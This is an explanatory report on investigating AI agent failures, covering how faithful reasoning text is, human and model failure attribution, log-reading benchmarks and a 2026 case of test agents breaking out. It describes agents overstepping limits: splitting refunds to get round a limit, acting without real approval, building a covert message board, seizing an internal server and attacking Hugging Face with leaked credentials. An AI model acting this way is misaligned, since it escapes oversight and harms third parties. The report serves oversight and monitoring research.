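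### What incomplete reasoning can still reveal

None of this means that investigators should ignore reasoning text. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025, as Young summarises them, that it can remain highly informative for monitoring even when it is unfaithful. The refund agent shows why. Suppose that a shop has records of 1,000 split refunds, and that the advice in the tool definition caused 100 of them. The reasoning text mentions the advice in 40 of those 100 runs, which is close to DeepSeek-R1's rate in Anthropic's test. It also mentions the advice in 18 of the other 900, where it made no difference. (All these numbers are invented.)

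| | Advice caused the split | Something else did | Share caused by the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the advice | 40 | 18 | 69% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 60 | 882 | 6% |

Before reading a particular text, an investigator would put the chance that the advice was to blame at 10%. If the text mentions the advice, the chance rises to 69%, which is an excellent reason to run a test. The chance falls only to about 6% if the text doesn't mention it, so the omission is a poor reason to skip the test.

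Hint tests may also make reasoning text look less useful than it is. A model needs no reasoning to copy an answer from a hint, but complicated sabotage usually takes some planning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text. However, Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold, so fewer tasks are protected by a model's need to write out its plans.

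OpenAI's tests suggest that actions alone would expose many highly destructive acts. Reasoning text is more useful when an honest mistake and deliberate misconduct look the same from outside, as when a model does badly on a test on purpose. The institute's simulated cybersecurity exercises offer another example. Astra often asked the user for permission to go beyond the task, and sometimes went ahead after receiving nothing but automated messages. A log of its actions would suggest that it might have mistaken these for approval. In some runs, though, the reasoning text showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. (It also often considered that the whole environment might be simulated, so the institute is unsure how Astra would behave in a real one.)

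### Eighty readers and a sum about sprints

Even a faithful text is useful only if people understand it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could tell which sentences in a reasoning text had influenced later ones. They gave 15 simple maths problems to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which produced 30 reasoning texts. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence had a different meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the original.

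Let M be the model, q the problem and s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ the sentences before the target sentence sₜ. An earlier sentence s_c is a cause of the target if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

where ≉ means that the two outputs differ in meaning. The models always chose the likeliest next word, so random variation could not produce a difference. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

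The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus. Each answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed a problem and the reasoning up to the target sentence. It marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause of the target sentence. As a clue, participants also saw how the target sentence would begin if that cause were missing.

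Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, but those who took longer did no better, and neither a technical degree nor experience with AI helped. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's. The score on Qwen's texts is worse than guessing, which suggests that readers were following some plausible rule that led them to the wrong sentences.

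Majority votes weren't much better. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and these shared choices were correct 40% of the time, according to the paper's results section. The abstract gives 42%, but the 40% must be right, because it comes to exactly ten questions and 42% would be ten and a half. (The 42% could be 21 out of all 50 questions, but the results section gives 40% for those too.) Ten out of 25 is a weak result, since guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time.

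In one of the questions participants faced, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how far he runs in a week. The answer is 540 metres, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters."

| Option | Earlier sentence | If the researchers delete it |
|---|---|---|
| A | An opening remark that James is doing sprints | The target stays the same |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres | The target stays the same |
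| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | The target changes |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." | The target stays the same |

C is correct by the study's definition, because without that filler sentence the model began to plan what to find instead of stating the length of a sprint. B is the natural choice because it contains the number, but the model could also get the number from the original problem, which was still part of its input.

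### How much the sprint question proves

C changed the model's next sentence, but the study did not test whether it changed the final answer. The models had solved all of these problems correctly, and a model that starts with a plan can still reach 540. A participant who chose B was wrong about what produced one sentence but could still have correctly identified the information the answer needed.

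The definition of a cause is also strict. It excludes any cause that has a backup, such as the 60 metres, which appeared both in the problem and in sentence B. The same difficulty arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire counts as a cause under this definition, because removing only one would not have saved the house.

Such backups are common in easy arithmetic because the question already contains nearly everything the model needs. Readers may do better when the reasoning produces something new. In a problem about a dance class, the model first worked out that 16 students remained and later set out to calculate 25% of 16. As the cause of that later step, readers most often chose the sentence that introduced the 16, which was correct. One question is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can trace a number that comes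 from a single place.

Agent logs contain many such facts, because a tool's result often appears nowhere else in the record. A reader who wants to know why an agent sent a second payment can check whether the first had failed. Levy and colleagues included no tool calls, so their 29% does not measure the accuracy of people who investigate agents. They also could not compare their results with human writing, because nobody can delete one sentence from a person's train of thought and run it again. That weakens their conclusion that these models are a new kind of language user, since participants might have found the question nearly as hard if a person had written the text.

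The study is still good evidence against assuming that each sentence in recorded reasoning caused the next. In the refund log, the agent wrote that the limit applied per transaction and then that two refunds of €90 were within it. Almost anyone would take the first sentence as the reason for the second. An investigator could test this by deleting the first sentence and letting the model continue. If the model still proposed two refunds, its stated interpretation of the limit was probably not essential to the plan, though the model could have fallen back on the system prompt. This test takes less computation than rerunning the whole task, but it requires a model that can continue from edited reasoning text.

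### A tool for finding mistakes in long reasoning

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, wanted to help people with a more familiar task, finding mistakes in a model's reasoning. They first gave nine experienced users a text that contained errors and asked what made it hard to check:

- The text was long and repetitive, and had no summary.
- The model went back and corrected itself, so readers lost track of which conclusion rested on which premise.
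- Readers had to verify facts elsewhere, for example with a web search.

Some users began with the plan and some with the key assumptions or results. One watched for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling.

The researchers then built ReasonDiag, an interactive display that splits a text into sentences, checks factual claims against the web and tests logical steps with a solver, a program that determines whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Suspected errors appear in red, and lines connect each one to the later steps that depend on it. One user traced a wrong answer in a 97-step calculation back to a subtraction in which the model had not reduced the thousands digit. Another followed a baseball statistic that the model first qualified with "but I'm not sure" and later treated as established, without finding any new evidence. Quoting only the later sentence from a log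 would make the model appear much more certain than it had been.

On a seven-point scale, sixteen users rated the tool 6.25 for locating errors and 6.06 for diagnosing them. The paper concludes that ReasonDiag helps people more than plain text does, but its user study can't support that. The study had no group that read only plain text, and the paper doesn't report how many errors the users diagnosed correctly, so they may have liked the tool without becoming more accurate.

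The automatic checker also raises many false alarms. On 13 texts with errors marked by people, an average of 30.6% of the sentences it flagged contained an error (precision), and it flagged an average of 80.1% of the errors (recall). At those rates, in a text with ten errors, it would find eight and also flag about 18 correct sentences. The researchers chose this balance because a missed error is worse for the reader than a false alarm. That seems reasonable as long as readers check the alarms, but one user complained that finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

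ReasonDiag could even encourage the mistake that Levy and colleagues found. Its lines run from premises to conclusions, and a language model infers them from the text. They show which statements logically support others, but not which sentences made the original model write the next one. That is fine for checking a calculation, but an investigator who used the lines to explain an agent's behaviour would be treating a second model's interpretation as a record of the first model's process.

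Many users never see a model's full reasoning. In March 2026, according to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI and Google gave both users and developers only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic gave users a summary and developers the raw text. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text to everyone. A customer who reads a summary will see what caused the model's output only if the raw text includes the cause and the provider's summary keeps it.

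### People checking an agent's work

People had trouble supervising machines long before AI agents existed. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating routine work turns people into supervisors but leaves them with less of the practice they need when something goes wrong. Later research found that people also watch a reliable machine less closely.

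Showing people how a model works doesn't necessarily help. In experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Those who could see how it worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A review of 106 experiments found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone.

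Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied the problem with an agent that operates a web browser. The agent, Magentic-UI, displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once:

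| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to a shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

These numbers measure the agent and its supervisor together, so they don't show how often people misread the log. In the failed pizza order, however, a log entry recorded three items in the cart, and the participant read and believed it, even though the browser on the same screen showed only two.

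In the second study, participants judged finished tasks with the help of one of three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a list of the task's requirements and how the agent had dealt with them. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The flowchart made this problem worse, because a sensible plan can hide a mistake in carrying out one of its steps.

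The researchers then designed a new interface around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it in the third study. They report the effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. A value of around 0.2 is usually considered small, and around 0.8 large.

| Measure | Effect of the new interface |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 (faster) |
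| Accuracy | 0.18 (no meaningful change) |
| Confidence in the agent when participants missed an error | 0.85 (higher) |

With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a real gain in accuracy. The higher confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels sure is less likely to ask for a second opinion. A company that measured only its staff's satisfaction and how quickly they reviewed logs would have considered the new interface a clear success.

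In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who worked with a coding agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes introduced a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many had looked for problems but either ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect or saw evidence of it and misinterpreted it.

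The researchers also tracked participants' eye movements, heart rate and clicks, because activity alone is a poor measure of oversight. In earlier interviews, one person described long exchanges with an agent in which they mostly told it to fix whatever wasn't working. A log of such a session would show a human involved at every step, which might satisfy an auditor even though nobody had examined the work.

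Professionals have similar habits. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who mostly made spot checks and relied on rules of thumb instead of reading everything. It also cites a small study of four software engineers whose attention declined as a task went on. Most logs are too long to read in full, so spot checks are sensible if the reviewer knows where to look.

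A company could test how well its reviewers read logs by mixing transcripts with known faults into their normal work. It should record whether they find the faults, how long they take and how confident they are. It should also include some harmless transcripts that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

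## Experiments on AI models that read logs

Experts take a long time to read agent logs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three hired experts looked for mistakes in 289 failed agent runs. The longer runs averaged 33 steps, and each expert took about 31 minutes to review one. At that speed, a company with 1,000 failures of that length a week would need 13 people reviewing them full-time.

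Companies therefore have a strong reason to let a language model read the logs first. Investigators do this too, as METR did with its analysis agents after the Hugging Face attack. A manager or regulator then sees the model's account of the log and may never open the log.

The model's task is hard because an agent can make a bad decision early and carry on. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the consequences may become visible only many steps later.

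### Naming the agent and the step

Researchers have turned this job into a task called failure attribution. Given a failed run, the reader has to name the responsible agent and the earliest decisive step. (Many runs involve a team, in which one agent makes the plan and others browse the web or open files.) The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let τ be the transcript, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now imagine that the agent had acted correctly at step t, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit. Call the altered transcript τ′. The mistake at step t is decisive if

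Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

In the refund log, at least three entries qualify. The shop would have kept control of the money if the agent had read the limit differently in entry 3, requested approval instead of paying in entry 4, or stopped before the second payment in entry 6. The correct answer is therefore entry 3. But the definition covers only the agents' own steps, so the answer cannot be the shop's ambiguous rule or the payment company's note, even if one of them caused the split. "Responsible" has a narrow technical meaning here that differs from legal responsibility.

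### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, software had assembled the team of agents, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs used Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

Three experts divided up the logs, named an agent and a step for each failure, and marked the answers they were unsure of, which made up 15% to 30% of each expert's answers. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, then checked each other's work. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log, partly because they sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the information was there. The experts relied on reading and reran nothing, so the benchmark's answer key is their interpretation of the logs.

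The researchers then had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways:

- **Whole log at once.** The model sees everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
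|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

These figures are for runs in which GPT-4o was not given the correct answer to the agents' task, which is closer to the situation of someone investigating a real incident. Accuracy was usually higher when it was given the answer. Averaged over both conditions, the best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. Accuracy on steps fell almost to zero for the longest logs.

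On short logs, all three methods did worse at finding the step than the random guess in the table. That comparison may be a little harsh, since *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) puts chance at 12.0% for the same logs. In that paper's test, a simple program that looked for error messages, repetition and drift away from the task found the right step in 17.2% of the long logs, as often as GPT-4o did. It also named the right agent more often (65.5% against 50.0%). GPT-4o was clearly better at finding the step in short logs.

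The models were more useful for spotting patterns across many logs. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors, even though they were often wrong about individual runs.

### Better readers in late 2026

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on part of Who&When. The last row of the table comes from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested its own method, SOAP, on half of the benchmark.

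| Reader | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in 2025, best result | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| SOAP with a small open model | 47.6% | 34.5% |

Claude Opus 5 also named the right agent in 82.1% of the long logs. However, the percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a test of only 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 is a single log. With so few logs, its true rate could be between about 24% and 58%.

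SOAP tries to correct a common mistake that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call downstream contamination. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent the following steps trying to recover. The failed recovery attempts look worse than the click, so a model that judges each step separately tends to blame a step that comes too late. SOAP uses a model's internal activity to estimate how much each later step drew on earlier ones, then uses that estimate to shift blame back to the earlier steps. *CoLFA* (2026) deals with two other obstacles, the interleaving of different agents' work in the log and the clutter that hides important content.

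*DeFA* (2026) also traces where the content of each step came from and what it later affected. With the open-weight model GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 52.7% of Who&When's failures. On a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, it reached 80.3%, but it identified the type of error correctly in at most 41% of cases. A summary produced this way could point to the right log entry and still give the wrong explanation.

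Zheng and colleagues think models' internal activity may contain information about errors that is missing from their answers. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of small open models as they processed the logs. For one of them, Qwen 7B, the probe found the step with the decisive error in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in 12.7%. This is promising, but they trained the probe on human labels, and decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early in the log. Some of the probe's success could therefore come from learning where labellers usually place the mistake.

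### When experts choose different steps

In and colleagues doubt that a failure has to have one correct answer. Their experts marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure, explained why, and did not try to agree. Of all the steps that anyone marked:

| Experts who marked the step | Share |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

Some of this disagreement was reasonable. If an agent wrote code before searching the web, an expert who expected a search first would see a mistake, while another might find the plan acceptable. But in some cases where only one expert marked a step, that expert may have been wrong, and no one can tell without reruns.

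Two careful readers may also be answering different questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step, which someone would have to correct to avoid the failure, from the origin, where the run first went wrong. A misunderstanding at step 4 might be the origin even if a routine check at step 9 could still have prevented the failure. Step 4 may matter more to a manager who wants to train the agent better, and step 9 to one who wants to add a safeguard.

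A study by In and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on how well they ranked the steps that most experts had marked. On long logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random ranking scored 0.13. Combining Claude with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-oss-120B, raised the score to 0.50, probably because different models made more varied suggestions than one model answering repeatedly.

From this, In and colleagues conclude that the poor results on Who&When came from the benchmark's design and not from any lack of ability in the models. That conclusion is too strong, because a score of 0.50 leaves plenty of room for improvement and another language model gave the favourable marks for the models' explanations. Still, their main point about scoring is sound, and *RecordRoute* (2026) already allows for it by accepting any of the correct agents or steps when a benchmark lists several.

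### Labels that a word counter can guess

Researchers can avoid disputes about what caused a failure by creating the failure themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures that its developers created by inserting an error into a successful run. They kept a run only if the error made it fail, so they knew which step caused the failure without asking experts.

Inserting an error can leave traces in the log, though. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game. The developers had inserted the error by giving the agent an extra instruction at one step and then letting it continue. The steps after the error contained no reasoning text, so a program that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of what the text said, correctly identified the step with the error in 310 runs.

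The wording of the faulty steps was a second giveaway. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that counts words and looks at each step in isolation. In one run, the agent declares that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step records that the book isn't there. A person would compare the two steps, but the classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs without comparing steps. GPT-4.1, which read the complete logs, found it in 58.8% of runs.

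Xu and Gao also trained two small language models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When they added relevant reasoning text after the error without changing the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most nine points. A company could therefore buy a log reader that scores almost perfectly on a test but fails when an agent's logs look slightly different from the test logs.

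Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with failures that agents produced on their own:

| Reader | Inserted errors | Natural failures | All 163 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The overall scores are identical, but only GPT-4.1 would be much use in a real investigation. (The inserted errors include all the coding tasks, so the subject matter may explain part of the difference.)

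Xu and Gao acknowledge that the classifier may sometimes have succeeded because the faulty step contained a plain statement of the mistake, which would be a legitimate clue. They did not test DeFA, so its 80.3% on Who&When Pro deserves some suspicion until somebody runs the same checks on it, especially as it scored 52.7% on the natural failures in Who&When.

### DoVer: changing the run to test the explanation

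A rerun can show whether an explanation was right, as with the tests suggested for the refund agent. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated this approach. The researchers had first rechecked 29 of the long Who&When logs and found the official answer uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of these, the agents had tried several strategies, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents had misunderstood each other, so blaming only one was arbitrary. In seven, the researchers could see no clear error at the step the experts had named. GPT-5 agreed with the official answer in 53% of the clear cases and only 7% of the uncertain ones, so a low score on this benchmark does not always mean the model misread the log.

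DoVer works in four stages:

1. A model divides the log into separate attempts, each beginning with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it proposes a faulty step and a reason.
3. It writes a correction, either to the plan or to an instruction from the coordinating agent.
4. Software restores the run to the moment before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

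If at least two of the three reruns succeed, Ma and colleagues count the explanation as validated. They count it as refuted if the agents followed the correction in at least two reruns but still made little progress. When the agents do not follow the correction, the result is usually inconclusive. Their three sets of web and research tasks produced 234 explanations:

| Result | Explanations | Share |
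|---|---|---|
| Validated | 49 | 21% |
| Partly validated | 16 | 7% |
| Refuted | 46 | 20% |
| Inconclusive | 123 | 53% |

The reruns refuted almost as many explanations as they fully validated. In one refuted case, the agents couldn't find a train's arrival time, and a model blamed the web agent for failing to locate a data file that the agent had already opened. The correction was to open the file again. The agent did so, and the run still failed. A person could have rejected that explanation by checking the log.

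GPT-4o wrote these explanations, and a newer model might do better. The inconclusive cases are harder to fix because many resulted from something the agents could not do. In one case, the correction was to jump to the bottom of a page, but the web agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one screen instead. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three previously inconclusive cases.

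Even a validated explanation may still be wrong, because a better instruction can make a run succeed without correcting the original mistake. The agents might also succeed on a second attempt by luck, so an investigator should rerun the unedited version from the same point and compare the two versions' success rates.

These tests require more than a transcript. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs for their reruns because the agents' messages alone were not enough to restore a run. They had to run the tasks again and save the state of the system at every step. If a provider gives a regulator only the messages, the regulator cannot repeat the experiment, even if the transcript is complete.

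### A range of suspect steps

A log reader can return a range of steps that should contain the decisive error, instead of naming one step. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how wide the range must be. If the user chooses a coverage rate of 80%, the range will contain the decisive error at least 80% of the time over many logs, provided the new logs come from the same mix as the past ones.

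One of their methods always starts the range at step 1 and cuts steps from the end. Suppose a shop has nine old failures in which experts have labelled the decisive step. (The numbers here are invented.) A model gives every step a suspicion score between 0 and 1. For each old log, software adds up the scores from step 1 to the labelled error and divides by the number of steps in the log. The nine results, in order, are:

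0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.14, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.33, 0.41

With n old logs and a coverage rate of 1 − α, the threshold is the k-th smallest result, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 80% coverage, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.33. The reasoning is simple. If the new log is like the old ones, its own result is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, and it will be among the lowest eight in 80% of cases.

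Now a new run with ten steps fails:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Running total ÷ 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

A model that had to name one step would choose step 5. The conformal method keeps every step until the running figure passes the threshold:

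| Coverage | Threshold | Steps a person must read |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.21 | 1 to 5 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 1 to 8 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 1 to 9 |

At 80% coverage, the reader can skip two of the ten steps, but the error will still lie outside the range in up to one log in five. The reader also has to work out which of the remaining eight steps was decisive, so a person still does most of the interpretation. For 95% coverage, the shop would need at least 19 labelled logs. With only nine, the software would have to return the whole log.

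Real results are not much better than this example. On Who&When, at 80% coverage, the best method that returned an unbroken range removed about 31% of the log. If reading time falls in proportion, a 31-minute log still takes 21 minutes. Feng and colleagues also found that the quality of the suspicion scores matters little for this kind of method, as long as the method suits where errors usually occur. Much of the saving on Who&When therefore probably comes from its errors tending to occur early rather than from the model's understanding of the log.

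The range is still less misleading than a single answer, because its width shows how uncertain the reader is. But the coverage rate applies to logs on average, not to each log, and it may no longer hold after the company updates its agent or an attacker does something new. It also depends on the labels, so if experts would have disagreed about the old logs, the 80% refers only to the steps that these particular experts chose.

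### What a regulator should measure and sample

A regulator that receives a machine-written summary should ask how often the model behind it makes each kind of mistake:

| Mistake in the summary | Figure to request | What to check by hand |
|---|---|---|
| It blames the wrong agent or step | Accuracy on natural failures, listed by log length, when the model did not know the right answer | A random sample of failures, with extra long logs |
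| It finds the right step but gives the wrong cause | Accuracy on causes, and how many reruns validated, refuted or failed to settle the explanation | The explanations of all serious incidents |
| It blames agents that did nothing wrong | The share of accused agents that had made a mistake | Cases in which it blames several agents |
| It treats a failed run as a success | The share of unflagged runs that turn out to be faulty | A random sample of unflagged runs |

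The figure for wrongly accused agents matters because some scores hide wrong accusations. On a benchmark called Aegis, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a program that blamed every agent in every log. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and the program scored 49.2% on a common measure that gives partial credit. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of the logs, compared with 1.5% for the program.

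Unflagged runs are the easiest to overlook. In Who&When, the model is told that every run failed, so a good score does not show that it would have detected the failure itself. Xu and Gao cite research in which models accepted failed runs because the runs ended in confident language. The split refund ended with two successful payments, so a summary of the shop's failures might have omitted it.

Suppose the model has flagged nothing in 10,000 runs. If an inspector reads 60 of them, chosen at random, and finds no fault, the true share of faulty runs is probably below 5%, but almost 500 runs could still be faulty. At 31 minutes each, reading the sample would take 31 hours, which is manageable for a large provider but a lot of work for a small one. The calculation also assumes that the inspector catches every fault in the logs, but people are poor at judging which sentences in a reasoning text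 influenced the rest.

For the sample of failures, two people should therefore read each log separately before they see the summary. It would also help to run a second model from a different developer over all the logs and have a person review the cases where the two models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the same conspicuous but harmless error message may mislead both models.

The summary should cite the log entry number for each factual claim. An inspector can quickly catch mistakes like the one about the data file, and use reruns only to test explanations that fit the record. Numbering the entries may also help the model. When Ma and colleagues added step numbers and a short reminder of the labelling rules, GPT-4o's accuracy on the long Who&When logs rose from 6% to 24%. If the two human readers still disagree after a rerun, the regulator should keep both explanations on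 file, because a later incident may show which was right.

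## Two incidents of 2026 and what their logs could establish

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into two systems. In late June they took control of a server inside the company, and from 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff noticed the June activity as it happened, traced its source and let it continue. They learned of the attack on Hugging Face only about a week after it happened, although the agents' transcripts recorded it in great detail.

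The agents in both cases were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each task describes a flaw in a program, which the agent has to use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but it let them install software through Artifactory, a package server that many of them shared.

### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

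The trouble began in training. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, an agent that needed an unavailable file left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. OpenAI then had at least three chances to recognise the problem:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
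|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
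| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents brought Artifactory down. Responders found an unauthorised user and signs that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement |

On 27 June the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, but not how far it had gone. Agents had created two administrator accounts the evening before, and the responders found the evidence of a takeover only on 5 July. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue, and two days later agents were running their own code on the server. OpenAI does not explain why the staff thought the run could continue.

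OpenAI's repair in July looks like a misreading of the agents' tendencies. OpenAI closed the route the agents had used and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents built a new message board on the replacement server by a different method. OpenAI had fixed a faulty server, but its later review of training records showed that the agents had also learned to look for unintended tools and share what they found, and closing one route did not change that.

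OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July about the message board or what it meant. Its own responders had identified the board on 27 June, but the information had not reached those leaders, so a more detailed log would not have helped.

OpenAI now monitors reasoning text much more widely. It claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded the system after it knew what to look for, and the alert of 27 June had also reached people. A new rule on uncertain alerts seems more valuable. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

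### How two companies discovered they had the same incident

The main events, with times in UTC, were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet and start the new message board |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posts them on the board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses confidential data to an agent |
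| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
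| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI's discovery began on 19 July, when its security tool flagged unusual activity by agents that were breaking into the company's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server.

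The two companies therefore identified the attacker by comparing records. Hugging Face had evidence of an intrusion, and OpenAI had transcripts of the agents carrying it out, but on 17 July OpenAI was still asking about the attack as a possible victim. The stolen credentials linked the two sets of records, much as shared codes now link records of a share order across brokers. If the agents had deleted the stored files, the companies might have taken longer to find the connection.

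Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

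The three parties could see different parts of the event:

| Party | Main records | What they were good for | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Records of its own systems | The intruders' actions on its servers | The agents' instructions and reasoning |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, network and server records, training records | The route out of the test, the models involved, how the behaviour developed | A direct view of Hugging Face's systems |
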